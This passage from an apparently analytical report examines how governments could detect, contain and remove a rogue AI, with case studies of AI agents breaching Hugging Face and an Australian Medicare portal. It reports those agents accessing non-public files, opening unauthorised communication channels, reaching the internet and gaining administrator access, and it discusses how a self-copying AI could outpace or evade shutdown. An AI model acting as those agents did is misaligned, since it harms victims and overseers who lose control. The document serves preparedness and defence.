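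Even if the United States managed it, domain names would not stop working immediately, because many intermediate computers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. More importantly, software can use the numeric addresses directly, without the names that people need because they can't remember long numbers. The Conficker worm eventually spread updates without domain names, and a more capable AI would be even less likely to depend on them.

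Physical disconnection would be harder to work around but much harder to carry out. Networks pass traffic to each other at exchange points, buildings where they connect their cables. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 of these worldwide. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry an estimated 99 per cent of internet traffic between continents. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government.

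Traffic is more concentrated than these numbers suggest. A few exchange points, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, handle a disproportionate share. By one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would still carry some traffic, and an AI may not need much.

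How much bandwidth an AI needs depends on what it is sending. A copy of the 1,000-gigabyte model in the earlier examples takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. Even over the slower connection, a short instruction to a copy that is already running would arrive almost at once. A partial shutdown could therefore greatly slow the spread of a large model while hardly affecting coordination between existing copies. Smaller models would spread more easily.

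Vermeer also considers AI tools that would compete with a rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies. He doubts that a tool under firm human control could beat a less constrained opponent, although free use of whole data centres might make up for some of the tool's restrictions.

### What a shutdown would do to the defender

An internet shutdown can contain an AI, but to remove it, people would still have to find each copy and delete it or switch off the machine it runs on. They would have to coordinate this without the internet.

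The methods that police have used against botnets would also mostly stop working during an internet shutdown. The clean-ups of the KV botnet and Emotet, for example, reached the infected machines over the internet. Officials would instead have to visit infected machines one by one or reconnect them, which might also reconnect the AI.

Shutting down the internet would also hamper the defender's own AI. If the agency runs it in a distant data centre, it could no longer monitor the ministry's network. A state with far more computing power than its opponent would lose much of that advantage, because its data centres couldn't communicate with the places under attack. Copies of the opponent's AI could continue separately if each had its own model and instructions.

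An internet shutdown would do the most harm to everyone else. Vermeer lists the control systems of critical infrastructure, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things that depend on the internet. A hospital with its own generator could keep the lights on but might lose access to patient records stored elsewhere. Grid operators might find it harder to balance supply and demand, which could cause a blackout even if nobody cut the power. The attacks in the Gulf showed this on a small scale, when damage at three sites disrupted several banks.

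Officials might not know when it was safe to end an internet shutdown. If they had removed 95 copies of an AI, they might still not know whether there had been 95 or 100. Restoring the connection too early could let any remaining copies spread again, but each day of delay would add to the damage from the shutdown.

Preparation could reduce some of this harm. Hospitals and utilities could practise working without the internet, and grid operators could keep a separate communications network. Vermeer also argues that governments should coordinate before a crisis, so they can take many local and regional measures together instead of relying on one global action by the United States. Switches like those Texas now requires would make such measures faster, but each government would still need to know which sites to switch off.

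## Finding the opponent in time

Before a state can use a lever against an attack, someone has to notice the attack, find the machines behind it and, in many cases, work out who is responsible. A defender can succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others. Suppose the agency notices that someone is copying a ministry's files and traces the connection to one of the two domestic servers. It may still not know whether a criminal gang, a foreign state or a rogue AI opened the account.

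Sometimes the opponent's identity doesn't matter, because a hosting company can close an account without knowing who opened it. But the agency can't threaten an operator with prison before it knows one exists, and a government that blames the wrong country could start a war. The server may also be a relay that only passes on instructions from elsewhere, in which case closing the account would leave the AI running. Chip export controls partly avoid these problems, because a government imposes them before any attack, on a rival it already knows.

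### RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run had different participants, who played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

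In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. Nobody tells the participants who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

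What the participants wanted to do in the first half depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

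The participants saw mobilising against China and asking for its help with a rogue AI as mutually exclusive responses. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

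Participants thought the government lacked much of what it would need. They wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, find out where it came from, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Most people with these skills work for private companies, and the government would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information. In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down particular machines instead of whole classes of them, which would require help from manufacturers at home and abroad. They also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for a channel to the Chinese government set up before a crisis. One group added secure communications, since the agents might have compromised the ordinary networks. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half.

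The exercises are good evidence of what officials would want to know in such a crisis, but not of how long it would take them to find out, because the organisers supplied the answer after one week of game time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it took nine days to identify them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and the agents in the test compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an AI system that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. By that date the company had closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their access and begun replacing credentials. It knew that autonomous agents were responsible, but not who was running them or which model they used.

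Safety restrictions slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A defender can avoid this delay by choosing and testing a suitable model before an attack, as Hugging Face now recommends.

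OpenAI had received several warnings by this time. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test itself, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. After an internal server failed on 4 July, responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. This also erased the agents' messages, which the responders didn't know existed. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new channel. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that they then coordinated even more aggressively.

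The problem in May and June was therefore more one of understanding than of detection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, which another team had already seen.

Another alert, on 19 July, started the investigation that identified the agents. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and by comparing what they had, they connected the cases within a day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack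 five days earlier and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported it to law enforcement.

### Where the agents ran and what stopped them

An investigator who finds the machine an attack comes from may still not have found the AI. The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, but they also used machines and accounts elsewhere. One of their bases was an application that an uninvolved customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. If a court had ordered Modal to close that application, the agents would have lost a base but continued running at OpenAI.

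Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where the agents were, but the agents kept operating. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to part of it.

OpenAI ended this by using its control of the research environment in which its models ran. On 20 July it blocked the test and cut off outgoing connections. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their parameters. Six days later it found and shut down one more version. Even with this control, OpenAI needed more than a week to find everything it wanted to switch off.

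OpenAI therefore stopped the agents through its control of the servers, but that control didn't protect Hugging Face during the attack, because OpenAI hadn't yet realised what was happening. The case also provides little evidence about the powers of a state. Neither company reported a court order or police action that helped to stop the agents. OpenAI controlled both the model and the machines, and it wanted the attack to end. A state facing a criminal with an open-weight model would have none of these advantages.

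### The Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion by an OpenAI agent took much longer to come to light. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using documents the government tabled in parliament in November. The intrusion happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

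| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim detected it | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identified its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from intrusion to notification | 9 | 83 |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. It told the Australian government 29 days later, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according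 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The first account of the damage was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI's email said the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister eight days later repeated this and rated the impact as low. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) quotes a later OpenAI statement that lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. OpenAI still maintains that the agent did not access any patient's records. A government that relies on a developer to report an attack may also have to rely on the developer's estimate of how serious it is.

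OpenAI could have shut this agent down at any moment, because it ran as part of the company's internal training and testing, but nobody noticed the intrusion until weeks afterwards. Taking the portal offline in September could only protect it from later intrusions.

### Warnings and emergency plans

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had described several of these weaknesses a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Their RAND report covers incidents in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts by itself. They found that governments and developers did not agree on the warning signs and had no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on developers, who tested and monitored their own models with little independent checking. A model might also behave differently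 in tests than in real use, and copies of open-weight models might run with no monitoring at all.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments work with developers to define loss of control and agree on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers decide in advance how to escalate a warning, and practise doing so. Such a procedure might have brought the late-May warning to the people who dealt with the July outage. They ask governments to consider making developers report incidents, a requirement that could have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI's email to Australia. Their other recommendations include protecting employees who report problems, tracking computing resources, and guarding model parameters against theft.

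Compulsory reporting would help only with developers that discover their own failures. Criminals would ignore the requirement, and a rogue AI would have no operator to report it. To find either, a state would need its own monitoring or information from victims and intermediaries. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

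Plans for what to do after detection are still at an early stage. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on AI already operating outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing it, neutralising it and making society more resilient. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, a report on preparedness by CNAS (2025) found that the government's AI Action Plan left questions open about how officials would carry it out and under what authority.

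### A race between copying and removal

Delay would matter even more against an AI that copied itself. Suppose the number of copies doubles every T days, and defenders remove a fraction f of them every D days. Between removals the number grows by a factor of 2^(D/T), and each removal leaves a fraction 1 − f. The population shrinks only if:

(1 − f) × 2^(D/T) < 1

This is the same as requiring f to be greater than 1 − 2^(−D/T), which gives the following minimum values:

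| Copies double every | Share to remove if defenders act weekly | Share to remove if defenders act daily |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | More than 50% | More than 9% |
| 2 days | More than 91% | More than 29% |
| 1 day | More than 99% | More than 50% |

If 100 copies double every two days, there are about 1,130 after a week. Defenders who then remove 90 per cent still face 113 copies, more than at the start, so they are slowly losing. If they remove 95 per cent, only 57 remain and they are winning.

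The fraction f depends on both finding copies and removing them. An agency that finds 95 per cent of the copies and removes 95 per cent of those removes only about 90 per cent in total. That isn't quite enough if the copies double every two days and the agency acts once a week. If the defenders first needed nine days to identify their opponent, as in the Hugging Face case, the 100 copies would have become about 2,260 before the first removal.

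None of these doubling times comes from a real AI. The agents at OpenAI regained their communication channel quickly in July, but OpenAI itself started new agents when it resumed the tests, so this was not self-copying. In reality, shortages of suitable machines and money would also slow growth. But the formula treats every copy as equally easy to remove. If some copies run in a country that won't cooperate, the defenders may never reach them, and those copies can keep multiplying however well the defenders do elsewhere.

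The formula may also explain why OpenAI's control of its servers was so valuable. The company could stop nearly all the agents at once by shutting down the models and locking away their parameters.

### Approving a response in advance

A pre-authorised response is an action that a legislature, judge or official approves in advance, to be taken only if a specified event occurs. If it lets defenders act daily instead of waiting a week for permission, they can remove a much smaller share of the copies each time and still win.

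If a rule of this kind had required OpenAI staff to stop any test in which agents used an unauthorised network route, they would have stopped this one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They would have lost some research time. The rule might only have postponed the attack, since agents found a new way out in July, soon after OpenAI repaired its systems and resumed testing. OpenAI now argues for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which leaves little time for people to meet before each step.

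How certain the state should be before it acts depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an attack would do $500 million of damage, and isolating the data centre behind it would prevent all of it. If isolation costs the centre's owner $3.9 million, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when the probability that the site is involved is above 0.8 per cent (3.9 ÷ 500). If the state has to isolate all fifty centres in a region, at a cost of about $190 million, the probability that the attack comes from that region has to be above 38 per cent (190 ÷ 500). Both calculations count only lost rent, and the threshold would be much higher if a hospital depended on one of the sites.

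RAND's participants would also have isolated suspect data centres regardless of who was to blame, so officials could approve that measure without waiting for attribution. However, a rule to retaliate by attacking the source of an intrusion would have gone badly wrong in July. Hugging Face's clues included an account at an outside company and the name of an OpenAI server, and one of the agents' bases belonged to Modal's customer. Suspending these for a day would have caused limited harm, but destroying the data on them would have hurt bystanders and erased the evidence that identified the agents.

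Rules can also have the wrong effect in situations nobody foresaw. Safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked an investigation by Hugging Face, which was a victim. An opponent that learned what triggers a shutdown might trigger one deliberately, making the state disable its own data centres. Participants in two of the RAND exercises also raised security and civil rights concerns about governments requiring shutdown switches in large numbers of products.

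Pre-authorisation is easiest to justify for small steps that officials can quickly reverse, such as suspending an account or isolating one site. Each step could expire after a day unless an official renewed it, which would limit the damage from a false alarm. A response that depends on who is to blame should wait for a person to examine the evidence, even though the opponent may use that time to spread.

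## Opponents beyond the border

Finding the machine behind an attack may achieve little if that machine is in a country whose police won't act. The fourth server in the example is in such a country. Lawyers have argued since the 1990s about how much power a government has over people and machines that reach its citizens only through a network.

### An old argument about borders

Johnson and Post (1996) argued in *Law And Borders* that the internet had broken the link between law and territory. A message arrives as easily from another continent as from next door, and neither party may know where the other is. They expected attempts to control information at national borders to fail, at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade, because there was too much traffic to inspect and a determined user could appear to be somewhere else. A government could then either outlaw access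 to the network or try to impose its rules on the whole world. Johnson and Post wanted it to defer to rules made by the network's users, unless its vital interests were at stake.

They also questioned whether such control was legitimate. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over a foreign gambling site because people in Minnesota could open it. By the same reasoning, Singapore could regulate every American website.

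Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that a state's power was narrower than this in practice but still useful. A state can enforce its laws directly only against people who are on its territory, have assets there, can be extradited to it, or are within reach of foreign courts that will enforce its judgments. It can reach others indirectly by regulating the local companies and property they depend on. This makes the forbidden activity harder or more expensive, which may be enough even if some people still get round the controls.

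*Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) supports this view with cases summarised in *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007). In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to keep French users away from its auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo said it could do this only by removing the auctions everywhere, but the court could seize its assets in France, and Yahoo removed the auctions. Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea, was meant to be a haven for companies that wanted to escape regulation. It failed partly because other companies would not deal with anyone based there.

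These cases suggest that Johnson and Post underestimated governments but were right about the side effects. French law restricted what Americans could buy on Yahoo, and Movius (2007) points out that the company ended up following the strictest law it faced. In 1995 a threat of prosecution in Bavaria led the internet provider CompuServe to block some discussion groups for its customers worldwide, because it couldn't block them only in Germany. Anthropic was in much the same position in June 2026, when it switched off two models for everyone. In *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, Post (2002) still maintained that traditional legal tools could not adequately settle whose law applied online.

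### What each side would predict for an AI

If Johnson and Post were right, an AI with copies in several countries would soon be out of any one government's reach. The agency could block the fourth server's address at the border, as China does with forbidden foreign sites, but the AI could send its traffic through a machine inside the country. Volt Typhoon did this with American home routers. The agency would then have to choose between cutting its country off from the rest of the internet and trying to control the whole internet.

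On Goldsmith and Wu's account, the agency should look for companies that the fourth server depends on. The server's owner may ignore the agency but still need a bank, a chip supplier and a network to carry its traffic. If those companies do business in the agency's country, the agency could make the server too expensive to keep by threatening them. The AI would gradually lose its reputable hosts and have to rely on places like Sealand.

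Kerr thinks Goldsmith and Wu chose examples that favoured their argument, because many involved businesses with assets to lose. He lists nine counterexamples, including Russian criminals who hacked with impunity from the former Soviet Union. In another, a man in the Philippines released the Love Bug virus in 2000 and caused billions of dollars of damage. The Philippines had no law against this, so prosecutors never charged him and the United States could not extradite him. Similarly, a country that has not yet outlawed releasing a self-copying AI could unintentionally shelter someone who does it.

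Kerr argues that whether a law works online depends on whom it regulates, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead in the technology at the time, and what enforcement costs. Copyright law can succeed even if many people break it, as long as artists and publishers sell enough. Laws are least likely to work when they target dedicated wrongdoers and need almost everyone to comply.

A self-copying AI would be close to this worst case. Suppose it has 1,000 copies, and 95 per cent of them are in countries that will shut them down. If all those countries succeed, 50 copies remain. Cutting spam by 95 per cent would be a great success, but if the remaining copies of the AI double every two days and can spread back across the borders, there will be 1,000 again in about nine days. An AI that needs thirteen expensive chips for each copy would probably grow much more slowly, which would give Goldsmith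 and Wu's approach time to work.

### North Korea and the Bybit theft

In February 2025, hackers stole cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, by compromising the interface it used to approve transfers. ABC Money's *North Korea Has Stolen More Crypto in 18 Months Than Most Nations* (2026) puts the loss at $1.46 billion and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history.

The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week of the theft and asked exchanges and other companies to block the stolen funds. But two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84 per cent of the money had been frozen. Investigators could still trace about 69 per cent and had lost track of about 28 per cent. In Farrell and Newman's terms, investigators had much of the panopticon effect but very little of the chokepoint effect.

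The 3.84 per cent comes to about $56 million. At $3 an hour for each chip, the other $1.4 billion would rent all 53,600 chips in the earlier example of a 75-megawatt data centre for almost a year. North Korea couldn't simply do this, since launderers take a share and a provider of that size would probably check who its customer was. But a freeze on this scale would do little to limit an AI that needed sixteen chips.

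Three of the state's usual means failed because the North Korean government protects the thieves:

- **Arrest.** American prosecutors have charged named North Korean programmers since 2018, but North Korea does not hand them over.
- **Seizure and power cuts.** No foreign court can send officers to a building in Pyongyang or order a utility there to disconnect it.
- **Economic punishment.** North Korea was already the third most sanctioned country in the world, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), so further sanctions had little left to threaten. PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that this kind of activity provides 13 per cent of the country's GDP.

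Other governments can also shield a state that protects such opponents. A UN panel of experts used to monitor the sanctions on North Korea, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. A group of countries that includes the United States and South Korea has since set up its own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate.

The poor result of the freeze had a different cause. Much of the stolen money passes through THORChain, a network that exchanges one cryptocurrency for another. Its operators have been unwilling to freeze suspicious transfers, according to ABC Money. An ordinary gang could have used the same network. The result was better where somebody was able and willing to intervene. After thieves stole $292 million from the platform KelpDAO in April 2026, the operators of the Arbitrum network froze $75 million, or about 26 per cent. The thieves then quickly moved the rest by another route.

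Shelter lets the thieves keep trying. A gang without it that loses a quarter of its money may also see its members imprisoned, while North Korea's hackers can start planning the next theft. Chainalysis estimated that the North Korean hackers stole 51 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, in 74 per cent fewer known attacks.

Estimates for 2026 are much less settled. CoinGeek reports that TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, counted about $643 million in North Korean thefts in the first half of the year, down from $1.7 billion in the same period of 2025. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* later put the total for 2026 at $7.4 billion, including a theft from the exchange Binance. If both figures are right, about $6.8 billion was stolen after June. Both come from one company with a commercial interest in the subject, so the later total needs confirmation.

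The thieves still depend on people outside North Korea. *When Crypto Theft Becomes State Policy* cites Chainalysis's finding that they typically launder the money over about 45 days, partly through Chinese-language services. Governments with authority over those services have several weeks to act, if they want to. North Korea's protection also doesn't supply thousands of advanced chips, so an AI sheltered there would be safe from foreign police but might have trouble growing.

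### A rival with its own police, grid and chips

A richer hostile state can supply the data centres that North Korea cannot. If it runs an unrestricted AI in them, the agency cannot get a hosting company to close the account or instruct a utility to cut the power. Export controls may slow the supply of new chips, but they don't stop the AI from running on the chips the state already has.

The rival also has an advantage at home, where it can question its cloud providers' customers, switch off suspicious sites and arrest the agency's spies. If each state can disable only the machines on its own territory, these powers largely cancel out, and the restrictions on the defender's AI matter more again. The defender may keep an advantage abroad, for example through American influence over chip design and the dollar, but rivals work to reduce it. *Infrastructural power* describes six strategies states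 use to deal with control points in the internet's infrastructure, including paying for new routes around them and building smaller local ones.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states rely on deterrence instead. They expect a state close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to alarm its rivals. The state could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and might then be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

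They describe a ladder of increasingly serious responses:

1. spying on the developer's staff and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Each side should know this ladder in advance, so that it doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, which could show that a site was only running ordinary consumer services.

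The threat works only if a state can't shield its project. They consider shielding impractical because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

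In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the objections that he and two RAND colleagues made in an earlier essay. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They add that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state might also hope to build superintelligence first and use it to prevent the attack.

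A simple model shows how these doubts combine. Suppose a rival values a successful project at 100 and would lose 50 if somebody sabotaged it. If p is the probability of sabotage, the rival does better to go ahead when:

100 × (1 − p) > 50 × p

This is true whenever p is below about 0.67. To sabotage the project, the other state has to notice it in time, dare to attack and succeed. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, p is only about 0.65, and the rival goes ahead. The numbers are invented, but a threat can fail to deter even when each step is likely.

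Mazarr is more worried that the threat might be believed. If it were, each side would watch the other's research with near paranoia and might start a war over a misunderstanding. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

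Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have published a reply to critics. The original proposal already partly answers the point about hundreds of targets, because it relies mainly on cyberattacks and calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary". The number of targets also depends on the aim. A training run that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place may be a single target. But China's existing chips could run about 200,000 copies of a large model, and an attacker who wanted to stop all of them would need to hit sites across the country. Sabotage therefore looks more plausible as a way to delay a rival's next AI than as a defence against its existing one.

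Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 partly support each side. They damaged three sites with conventional weapons, but Mazarr has hundreds in mind. A war was also already under way, so the strikes provide little evidence about whether a government would start one to stop a training run.

A restricted AI would also be of little use for much of this ladder. If its rules forbid breaking into other people's computers, its government would need human hackers or a less restricted model to carry out cyberattacks.

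Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends better intelligence, continued investment so that neither side falls far behind, and above all a society that can withstand attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side complete control. He and Hendrycks differ mainly on this point. If AI research became fully automated and progress accelerated sharply, a promise of restraint would be much harder to keep.

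The two proposals also conflict on how to treat data centres. Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and harden them, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want an understanding that nobody will fortify the largest ones. Mazarr's approach has a drawback for a defender that hopes to use physical force against a rival's AI, because the rival can protect its data centres in the same way.

### An AI that no state wants to shelter

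Governments have more reason to cooperate against a rogue AI, because it serves none of them. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that if one state loses control of its AI, all the others are in danger. They also think every state has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Mazarr, who opposes the threats of sabotage, likewise suggests that the United States and China coordinate on risks they both fear.

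Cooperation between governments would solve much of the problem of reaching opponents abroad, because each government could use its own police and utilities on its own territory. The United States and China control most of the best hardware, so an AI that needed it would have few other places to run. A small model could still keep running on ordinary machines in countries that lacked the skills to find it.

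Governments might still shelter a rogue AI without meaning to. Officials warned by a rival may suspect a trick to get into their data centres. They may want to keep a captured copy for study, or think they can use it against someone else. A government whose own military AI escapes has a strong reason to say nothing until it has tried to fix the problem alone. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to work with China once they suspected a rogue AI, but they were playing American officials, and no one had to make China's decisions.

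They also wanted a channel to the Chinese government before any crisis, and the two countries have since agreed to create one. Axios reported that, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It is unclear whether that exchange took place or whether either government has used the channel to report an incident.

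Such a channel would be useful against a fast-spreading AI only if it could carry a warning within hours, with enough technical detail for the other side to recognise a copy of the AI. OpenAI took weeks to warn Australia about the Medicare intrusion, even though no military rivalry encouraged secrecy. American and Chinese officials would also have to decide in advance what they could share without revealing how their own systems work.

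Each government could shut down the copies on its own soil without letting in the other's police. But each would have to believe that the other had deleted every copy, including any in a military data centre closed to foreign inspectors.

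## How large a capability gap these advantages can cover

A state's control of law, infrastructure and physical force can probably make up for an AI that is slower or somewhat weaker than the opponent's. It helps much less against an AI that takes over new machines faster than people can find them. Researchers have measured part of the capability gap between the two AIs.

### The gap in 2026

Most public measurements compare open-weight models, which criminals can run without restrictions, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

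The lag in cyber skills may be longer. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind as of 16 October. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch's figure doesn't show that the lag is growing again.

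The gap looks wider on the hardest tasks. British and American government institutes tested how far the open-weight Kimi K3 could get towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels.

All these figures favour a defender who can use the best closed models, but not every defender can. Hugging Face, for example, had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion. A defender in that position has no better AI than a criminal who downloads the same model. The figures also don't cover a hostile state that keeps its best models secret, or a rogue AI that escapes from a leading developer. The secret models or the rogue AI could be more capable than anything the agency in the example can use.

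### Why months of lag don't give the odds

A weaker model can do as well as a stronger one if its user can afford more attempts. In the simulated 32-step intrusion, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. If each attempt with Kimi K3 has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, roughly the same as a single attempt with the best closed models. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true success rate, and in a real network each failure gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. But open-weight models are much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder, so extra attempts cost the attacker little.

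A lead of some months also helps only if defenders use it. Suppose the best closed models learn to exploit a new kind of flaw, defenders start fixing it immediately, and the share of unfixed machines halves every two months. Criminals whose models are ten months behind would find about 3 per cent of machines still vulnerable. With a seven-month lag they would find about 9 per cent, and with a four-month lag 25 per cent. But the share may stop falling because some owners never fix their machines, as happened with the Conficker worm.

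### Putting the levers together

In the earlier calculation, a state with three levers had a 64 per cent chance that at least one would work if each of the five conditions held with a probability of 0.8. That chance rises to 86 per cent at a probability of 0.9, but falls to 20 per cent at 0.6 and 3 per cent at 0.4. A more capable opponent probably makes several conditions less likely at once, so a moderate increase in its ability could make the levers much less useful.

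| Condition | Near parity | Opponent clearly better at digital work | Opponent far beyond any human |
|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on things other people supply | Yes | Yes for chips and power, less for rented servers | At first, but not once it can build its own |
| Few parties supply them | Yes for thousands of chips, no for sixteen | The same, but hijacked machines add many unwilling suppliers | Unclear |
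| The state can reach those parties | Yes at home and in friendly countries | Yes, unless the AI has persuaded or hired them | Doubtful |
| The state finds it in time | Often, though it may take days | Mainly if it makes mistakes | Unlikely |
| The state can bear the cost | Yes for single accounts and sites | Sometimes, because it hides among honest users | Only if the alternative is worse |

When the two AIs are almost equally capable, these advantages can make up for a large difference in speed if the state also loosens some of its own AI's restrictions. In the example of the four servers, the opposing AI makes sixty moves while the agency's AI waits for one approval. If the opponent's work is spread evenly, closing three servers cuts its moves to fifteen, which still leaves the agency far behind. But if an automatic reviewer also cuts the wait for routine steps from ten minutes to forty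 seconds, the two sides move equally fast. To stay level, the agency would have to keep closing accounts as the opponent opened new ones.

### Many AIs of ordinary ability

An opposing AI might be better than any human team at breaking into systems, earning money and writing messages, but have no physical body. Some people who worry about such AIs argue that they could win by outnumbering people, even if they weren't cleverer.

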